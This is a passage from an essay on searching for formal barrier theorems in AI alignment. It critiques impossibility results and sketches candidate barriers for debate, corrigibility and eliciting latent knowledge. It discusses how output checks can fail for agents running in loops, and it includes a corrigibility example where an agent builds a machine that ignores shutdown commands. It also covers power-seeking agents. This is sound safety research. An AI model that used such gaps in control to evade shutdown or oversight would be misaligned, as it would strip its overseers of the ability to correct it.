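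Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so one could in principle test every input. This would take about a million tests for 20-bit inputs, but about 10^301 for 1,000-bit inputs. It takes less computation to run the judge function on each output and replace rejected outputs with a harmless default. The complete system then never gives an unacceptable output, even if nobody understands the network inside it. The hard part is writing the judge function. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also warns that the guarantee may no longer hold when a model runs in a loop as an agent, since the judge function assesses only single outputs. The suggested remedy is to force the agent to stop after a limited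 number of steps.

Nayebi's undecidability theorem also concerns arbitrary agents, here ones that an attacker may have modified. Nayebi gives a randomized polynomial-time check for a limited number of steps, and adds that a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agent passed without revealing anything else about it.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that checking a finite system covers only that system at one moment. A general AI that rewrites itself would become a different system, and no algorithm can decide for every possible rewriting rule whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. A second AI that supervises the first would have to be just as general, so its own safety would be equally hard to verify.

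But developers don't have to allow every rewriting rule. They could accept only updates that come with a proof that the property still holds. Checking a given proof is straightforward, but this policy would also reject safe updates for which nobody has found a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as sacrifices, because they give up generality, speed or exactness. The theorem does not show how large the sacrifice must be, since it is consistent with rejecting one safe update in a million or all of them.

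### Results that prove too much

Critics of Deolalikar's proof asked whether the same argument would also prove something false. This test is also useful for impossibility results about AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 results, including Gödel's and Arrow's theorems, as well as Goodhart's law, which is marked as unproven. One entry is Yampolskiy's argument that people cannot safely control a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that its proof covers only explicit control, where the system takes every order literally, and depends on self-contradictory orders. They add that the proof applies equally to humans and even to self-control. Since people control themselves and each other to a useful degree, the proof must concern a much stricter kind of control than safety requires.

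Yampolskiy's proof that superintelligence is unpredictable, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), has a similar limitation, since it rules out only predicting every decision a superintelligence makes. The proof is that a person who could do this would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But a chess beginner can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict any of its moves, and people might likewise be able to predict that an AI system will leave its off switch alone. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible.

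*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims to rule out debate, interpretability research and automated safety verification, on the grounds that AI systems need to be able to approximate any function. But we can infer little about one carefully chosen function from what its whole class can do. Polynomials, for example, can approximate every continuous function on an interval, including very badly behaved ones, yet x² stays between 0 and 1 for every x between 0 and 1.

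*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) calls alignment "a fundamental logical contradiction". It argues that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But training doesn't pick policies at random, and members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find. The fractions have measure zero among the real numbers, yet anyone can write down 1/2. The paper also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, but that result concerns the hardest cases, which developers can try to avoid.

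These results can still correct exaggerated claims, such as the promise of a universal safety checker. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the theorems based on logic and computability rule out 100% guarantees of security. The most relevant part of their survey for a barrier search is the category of indistinguishability, where different causes produce the same data. It includes the planner theorem on inferring preferences. The barriers for debate and eliciting latent knowledge work in much the same way, since each pairs a good case with a bad one that the method cannot distinguish from it.

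### How to search for a barrier

Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, describes a research strategy of finding barriers under the most favorable assumptions and then designing methods that avoid them. A useful search would need to

1. fix a formal target that matters for safety and isn't impossible for trivial reasons,
2. name a property that current proposals share but other conceivable proposals lack, and
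3. build an agent or environment that has the property and fails to reach the target.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) follows this pattern quite closely. It studies training methods that preserve support, which can make an output less likely but never reduce its probability to exactly 0. Deployed systems do have this property, but how much it matters depends on the target. If a model must never be able to give a certain output, such a method fails even when the remaining probability is 10^(−30). A useful target would have to tolerate risks that small.

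Debate already has a barrier theorem with an exact family. For the other three alignment problems, here is one candidate each.

A small barrier to corrigibility can be proved for all agents that judge a plan only by three numbers: its value for the normal task, a score for the agent's own shutdown, and the probability that someone presses the button. Suppose such an agent has to build one of two machines, which are worth 9.99 and 10 for its task and match on the other two numbers. In one world only the first machine obeys shutdown commands, and in another only the second does. The numbers are the same in both worlds, so the agent makes the same choice in both, and in one of them it builds a machine that ignores shutdown commands. This violates the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues. A designer can get around the barrier by including other machines in the shutdown score. A more interesting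 theorem would show that one of the requirements still fails even with that change.

**Value specification.** Suppose a method assumes that people make random errors and that temptation leads some of them to overrate cake by 1.5. Anna chooses cake over fruit at lunch 62% of the time. In the standard model with β = 1, cake may be worth 0.5 more to her than fruit, or it may be worth 1 less, with temptation making up the difference. No amount of data on these lunches can distinguish the two cases. But if temptation has no effect on orders placed a week ahead, Anna would order cake 62% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. A useful theorem would identify which combinations of biases remain indistinguishable in every situation researchers can set up, and show which experiments are worth running.

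A barrier theorem for eliciting latent knowledge could avoid defining knowledge by having the designers plant a fact in the predictor, such as whether the diamond is fake. The theorem would cover training strategies that never choose a reporter if another one fits the labels equally well and is both shorter and faster. In the test world, the predictor splits the fact into a million random bits, scattered among its variables, so that the fact is true when an odd number of them are 1. Any 999,999 of these bits reveal nothing about the fact, and cryptographers know how to calculate with such split values without recombining them. The direct translator would then need a long list of the bits' locations and at least a million steps. If the human simulator is shorter and faster, no strategy in the family chooses the translator. A proof would have to show that the rest of the predictor's calculations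 offer no shortcut to the fact. Ordinary training would probably never produce such a predictor, so the theorem would only rule out a worst-case guarantee.

### Whether the search is worthwhile

The main argument for looking for a barrier is that finding one can save years of work on methods that cannot succeed. In the earlier example with Bayes' theorem, a barrier changed the estimate most when the stall was short and few people had worked on the problem. Alignment has been stalled for less time than P versus NP, and fewer people have worked on it.

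The strongest objection is that researchers may formalize the wrong thing. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, helped prove that optimal agents tend to seek power for a wide range of possible goals. Turner later wrote that the mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward had "misdirected thousands of hours" into such theorems. A proof can be correct and still describe agents that nobody will build. Barrier theorems are especially prone to this error because they depend on descriptions of both the target and the proposals for reaching it.

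Work on theory also takes people away from experiments and policy. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theoretical foundations, especially in the short term. AI has made proofs and refutations easier to produce, but choosing definitions that match the real problem still takes a great deal of human effort, and mistakes in those definitions are harder to notice.

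Finally, people may take a barrier as a reason to give up, as happened to some extent with natural proofs. The risk is greater in alignment, where papers like Yao's already present limits on particular methods as proof that the goal is unreachable. Authors can reduce this risk by stating which property a new method would need in order to escape the barrier.

A modest search for barriers seems justified where several proposals clearly share a property, as debate proposals do. If researchers still disagree about how to define the goal, as with corrigibility, comparing definitions is probably more useful than proving barriers for one of them.

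### Programs that support alignment theory

Several organizations began or expanded such work in 2025 and 2026. Aaronson has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. The group also asks alignment researchers to send it problems. The Alignment Research Center offers ten-week positions to visiting mathematicians and computer scientists. In October 2025, Aaronson and Nayebi presented their work at alignment meetings of the UK's AI Security Institute.

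Tsimerman announced a move from mathematics to AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026. In September, he began setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel, though unsure how worried to be about extinction. Gowers calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

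Irving, who co-invented debate, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public discussion in August between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of "Corrigibility". Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align superhuman AI, and Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.
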